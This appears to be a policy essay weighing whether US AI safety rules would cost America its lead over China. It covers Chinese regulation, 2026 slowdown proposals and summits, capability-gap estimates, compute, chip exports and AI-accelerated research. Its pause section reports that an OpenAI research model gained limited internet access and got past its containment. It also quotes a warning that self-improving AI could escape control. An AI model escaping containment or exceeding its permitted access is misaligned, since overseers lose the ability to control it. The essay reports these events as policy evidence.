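The CAC's first draft of the generative AI rules, in April 2023, was much stricter than the final text. It required generated content to be true and accurate, gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and set specific fines. The final text calls for effective steps to improve accuracy, drops the retraining deadline and the specific fines, and adds the exemption for research.

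Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that China's AI rules give the public little protection and mainly signal to industry that the state wants growth. She calls the approach "strategically lenient" and thinks it may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones but increase the risk of accidents. Her argument is the best reply to anyone who cites Chinese law as proof that strict regulation is harmless, because if she is right, the long list of rules makes the burden on firms look heavier than it is.

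Her thesis fits the restraint of recent years. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC "has not rushed to issue new hard laws" since its generative AI rules and relies on annual updates to the safety framework. The thesis fits political content less well, because Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) describes the Communist Party's focus on information as "unwavering". Leniency can also end abruptly. Abiri cites an earlier article in which Zhang argued that Beijing had used its crackdown on internet platforms to push them towards core technologies, including AI. A government that steers companies this way could also slow them down, and could do so faster than Congress could pass a law.

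Chinese developers have gained ground while facing a compulsory check before launch, which gives some support to critics of the competition argument. But the fact that China regulates AI too doesn't show that a new American rule would leave the US lead intact. The current lead already reflects any delay Chinese rules cause, so a new American rule would reduce it unless Beijing added a new restraint of its own.

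### Is China in the same race?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that American companies and commentators largely created the story of a race to superintelligence. He says there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to get there first, but the story could come true if both governments act on it. He still finds it plausible, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

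Official documents partly support his view. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, and no comparable Chinese programme is publicly known. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Lohn told the same commission this April that American companies compete to build the most capable system at any cost, while Chinese ones compete for reach by offering free models that are good enough for many uses. Beijing's AI Plus plan of August 2025 likewise set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI.

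Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025 can support either the view that China is in an AI race or the view that it is not. He called for mobilising the whole nation's resources to make China self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software. But he also wanted the work to focus on applications, and he spoke of unprecedented risks that required early warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed that meeting, later warned that AI able to improve itself could escape control (Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*).

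Companies can have larger ambitions than the state. Alibaba's chief executive has made artificial general intelligence the firm's primary objective, according to a Bloomberg report that Amadori and colleagues cite. Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is therefore stronger as an account of Chinese state policy in 2025 than as a forecast. Part of the American worry also remains, because a Chinese laboratory could overtake American ones even if Beijing never planned a race to superintelligence. But his case does weaken the claim that a few months' delay would give a decisive weapon to a government already trying hard to build one.

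### The slowdown calls and the summit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on leading laboratories to slow down. He wanted democracies to slow only as much as they could without losing their lead, to keep chip controls on China, and to try to bring China under similar limits on the pace of development.

Beijing reacted coldly to the proposal. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) called the proposal an attempt to turn a temporary lead into permanent barriers, and one argued that compliance costs would slow latecomers more than leaders. To support this, the newspaper quoted Sacks, who had called the proposal "a regulatory capture". In Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk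 fragmenting global governance* (2026), Xin Qiang of Fudan University instead complained that Washington's fixation on China was pushing safety aside.

Global Times is a state newspaper, so these comments are better evidence of Beijing's public position than of what it would accept in private. They were also a response to an offer under which China would have agreed to stay behind, and a government could refuse that and still accept equal limits. John Strand, a security executive, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". This is the coordination problem in the payoff table, and neither side had offered the other any way to check that it was slowing down.

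Trump and Xi met in Washington two weeks later. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents but made no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also scheduled further AI talks for November (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026), and the White House said China had accepted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). An incident channel could stop a runaway system from causing a military crisis, but it doesn't commit either country to slowing AI development.

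China has since put more effort into international institutions. On 6 November its legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (People's Daily, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, and Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi risks little by making such appeals while Trump is sure to decline. Still, the competition argument depends on the assumption that Beijing would never slow its own firms in return for US limits, and Washington has not tested that assumption by offering equal, verifiable limits.

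## How large is the US lead, and how much of it would safety rules cost?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. A requirement to publish safety plans would barely shorten that lead, and a 30-day review would shorten it by at most about a month. A licensing system as slow as American drug approval could eliminate it.

### Four months or eight?

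Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models have trailed American ones on that index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

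CAISI scores models with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher should solve it about 91% of the time.

The measured US lead depends heavily on the choice of test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Developers can't tune a model to a test they have never seen, and when every good model gets nearly full marks on a public test, their scores can't differ by much.

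Percentage gaps in news reports have the same weakness, and they don't convert directly into months. Stanford's AI Index found that the American advantage on one popular ranking fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the gap at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in October and called it a record low.

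The biggest dispute of the year was over Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. RANE's *China* (2026) reported that it ranked third on a widely used index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the US lead might have collapsed. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* was more cautious, estimating that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5.

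Some evidence points to a larger gap. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* notes that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had the model attack a simulated company network. It got through 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

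The size of the lead depends on how it is counted, even within one index. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the American model just above it, the one just below it, or a smooth trend line. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, or eight index points. That gap is not the same as the one between China and the United States, though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, a rate at which eight points would take seven months. Both figures can be right if progress has recently been faster than the long-run trend, but the three-month difference between them is still larger than the delay from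 a 30-day review.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. A 2026 forum comment (*It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*) put the public gap at under two months that spring but the true gap at about six months, because Anthropic already had its Mythos model in February and had not released it. The commenter guessed that Moonshot releases models within weeks of finishing them. If so, public comparisons understate the American lead.

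### Compute

The American advantage in compute is much larger. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power in 2026 as Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and its flagship chip delivers about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain roughly four years behind until 2030.

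Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. To estimate this, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the racks. They put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

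Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger, but a single site is a poor guide to how much computing power Chinese developers can use. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that Z.ai had finished a site much larger than Horinger, using only Chinese chips, and switched on part of it. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. The Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve times Horinger's capacity.

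The United States has much more compute than China, but its lead in AI is only months. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15%. Chinese models were already close behind at that time. Chinese developers have made up part of the difference with efficient design and distillation. More compute still lets American companies run more experiments and serve more users, so the advantage could matter more as AI systems do more of the research.

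### Adoption, energy and robotics

China may already lead in how widely people use its models. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights and charge less than foreign competitors. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the sharing site Hugging Face, more than for any other model family. A 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese models were up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones, according to Huxiu's Chinese translation.

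Stanford's 2026 index also put China ahead in robots, and Cottier and Bye describe China's energy as abundant. But *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) still puts the United States ahead in data centres of all kinds, with 56 gigawatts of capacity against just over 24 in China. Rules on frontier models would have little direct effect on any of this. An American official who worries about adoption should worry more about price and the shortage of good American open-weight models than about these rules.

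### What three kinds of rule would cost

**Publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.** California's SB 53 doesn't make a developer wait for permission to release a model, so any delay comes from staff time. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by Andrea Renda, estimated that to meet related duties under the EU's AI Act, a company without a quality-management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,000 a year maintaining it. The higher setup figure is less than 0.1% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. The European estimate covers a different kind of product, and spending doesn't translate directly into delay, but a week per model seems a generous estimate.

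**A pre-release review of up to 30 days** could delay each release by at most about a month, provided officials keep to the limit. The delay would be shorter if they tested the model while the developer ran its own final checks. Delays wouldn't accumulate from one model to the next.

The delay from **licensing, or limits on the pace of development**, is the hardest to estimate because it depends so heavily on the design. A licence that took three months would use up much of the present lead. If an AI agency took as long as American drug reviewers, about ten months, the delay would exceed most estimates of the lead. A rule that halved the pace of development for a year would set American developers back six months.

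OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 offer a check on these guesses. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pauses total about 25 days, but that overstates the delay because the first covered only some training.

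The table shows the lead that would remain after each of these delays, calculated with the formula from the first section, *L* − (1 − *f*)*d* + *c*. It assumes no new delay in China (*c* = 0). The first figure in each cell assumes that none of the American delay reaches Chinese developers (*f* = 0), and the second assumes that half of it does (*f* = 0.5).

| If it applied to every US frontier developer | Delay | Starting from a 4-month lead | Starting from an 8-month lead |
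|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | 1 week | 3.8 to 3.9 months | 7.8 to 7.9 months |
| Pauses as long as OpenAI's | 25 days | 3.2 to 3.6 months | 7.2 to 7.6 months |
| 30-day review | 1 month | 3 to 3.5 months | 7 to 7.5 months |
| Three-month licence | 3 months | 1 to 2.5 months | 5 to 6.5 months |
| Half the pace for a year | 6 months | China 2 months ahead, to a 1-month lead | 2 to 5 months |
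| Licence as slow as drug review | 10 months | China 6 months to 1 month ahead | China 2 months ahead, to a 3-month lead |

OpenAI's actual pauses probably delayed the US less than the table suggests, because they affected one company and its American rivals could keep working. The pauses also show that weak safety measures cause delays of their own. OpenAI lost eleven days because a model got past its containment, and a rule that prevented such failures would make up for some of the time spent following it.

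It is uncertain how much a delay to US developers would also delay Chinese ones. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that distillation from Claude partly explains Kimi K3's quality, but nowhere near all of it. The assumption that half of the delay carries over is therefore plausible but unproven. The share may be higher for a pre-release review than for other kinds of slowdown, because Chinese developers can't distil a model that hasn't been released.

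### What other industries suggest

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Columbia law professor Anu Bradford argues that countries don't have to choose between the two. She attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to other causes: a market still divided among national rules and languages, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and too few skilled immigrants. Her argument weakens the case for using Europe as a warning against regulation, but it doesn't show that regulation has no drawbacks. American laboratories already have the capital and talent that Europe lacks, so a delay in releasing models might matter more to them than to a European start-up that can't find investors.

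The Porter hypothesis goes further. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules push firms to find better methods, and that the savings can exceed the cost of compliance. A 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues found fairly good evidence that such rules encourage innovation but mixed evidence that they make firms more competitive. Better containment and security could bring an AI laboratory similar savings, but those savings could take years to appear, which is too slow to protect a lead of a few months.

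The best evidence that regulation can hurt technology firms comes from studies of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) compared firms by how much they sold to Europeans, and found that exposure to the law cut profits by about 8% and sales by about 2%. Small technology firms were hurt most, and the largest hardly at all. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture investment in EU technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared, and that launches of new ones fell by half.

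These researchers measured what changed after a law took effect, so their evidence that regulation does harm is stronger than Bradford's evidence that it doesn't, which comes from comparing continents. Their findings apply well to broad state laws that cover thousands of small firms, the laws Adam Thierer complained about to Congress, but poorly to SB 53, whose heavier duties fall on a handful of very rich companies. The GDPR also restricted data that many apps' business models depended on, and a duty to publish a safety plan imposes no comparable restriction.

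### Chips, smuggling and theft

US decisions about chip exports could change the lead more than a month of safety testing would. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a scenario in which China receives three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026. It calculates that these exports would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so three million would equal roughly 37 Horingers.

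The administration is open to a charge of inconsistency because its officials warned that safety rules would help China, then in January 2026 loosened the controls that hold China back most. Anthropic warns of a future in which authoritarian governments overtake America "on the back of American compute". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips, but CFR, which doesn't have that interest, reached a similar conclusion.

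One defence of the sales is that if China can cut off supplies that American industry needs, refusing to sell chips could also damage American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said an earlier resumption of Nvidia sales was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of essential materials, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. A second defence is that selling Nvidia chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on them, while cutting off sales pushes those companies to build a rival industry. SemiAnalysis describes Chinese firms adapting to scarcity, but it also reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. And Beijing is pursuing self-reliance in chips whether or not Nvidia sells there. The first defence is therefore stronger, but it justifies a trade made under pressure and doesn't show that selling the chips wouldn't reduce the US lead.

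Smuggling helps China more by giving it finished American chips than by increasing its own chip production. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Theft of a finished model would do far more damage to the US lead, so security requirements for American laboratories might protect the lead more than they reduce it.

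### Can America slow down and stay ahead?

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposes that the US slow China's progress while American laboratories slow their own. He asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

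In terms of the formula, he wanted to raise *c* by enough to offset *d*. Suppose American developers slowed by four months, and their Chinese rivals slowed by two months as a result. The US lead would shrink by two months, and tighter controls would have to set China back by another two months to make up for it. The American delay would begin at once, but the controls would take effect gradually, because Chinese developers would keep the chips they already had and the lack of new ones would hurt them more each year.

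*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the president called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it a strategy of containment. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump. Each complaint fits one half of the plan, since slower American development would help China but the loss of chips would hurt it. Leavy's objection would be right about a slowdown without tighter chip controls, which the US might get if companies slowed voluntarily and the administration kept approving chip sales.

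Other critics questioned Amodei's premises or his commercial position. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. That is a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it isn't evidence that the present pace is safe.

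### If AI speeds up AI research

The estimates so far assume that a month of lead is worth the same whenever it comes. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November by the evaluation group METR, gives a reason to doubt this. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

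Suppose American developers double their pace while Chinese developers continue at the old one. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, a six-month American lead would grow to 18 months after a year. If a rule halted all American progress for the first month, the lead would grow to only 16 months. The halt would shorten the lead by two months, rather than the one month it would have at the old pace, but America would still end the year much further ahead than it began.

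China could also go through the same acceleration six months later. The lead would then stay at six months, but the difference in capability would double. Supporters of the competition argument can fairly say that this makes each month of the lead more valuable. The 2026 measurements don't yet show a steadily growing lead. The estimates were eight months in April and six in June, one went as low as three in July, and the warning of nine came in November. These figures cover different models and use different methods, and public tests would miss any advantage that American companies kept to themselves.

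Faster research also changes which rules would most reduce the US lead. A 30-day review delays a model's public release, but the developer can keep using the model internally to continue its research. A limit on the pace of development, such as the one in the SAFE AI Act draft, would slow the research itself. If the acceleration continues, that limit could reduce the lead by far more than the six months in the table. The acceleration would also strengthen the case for some control over automated research, because developers would have less time to notice and correct a dangerous system.
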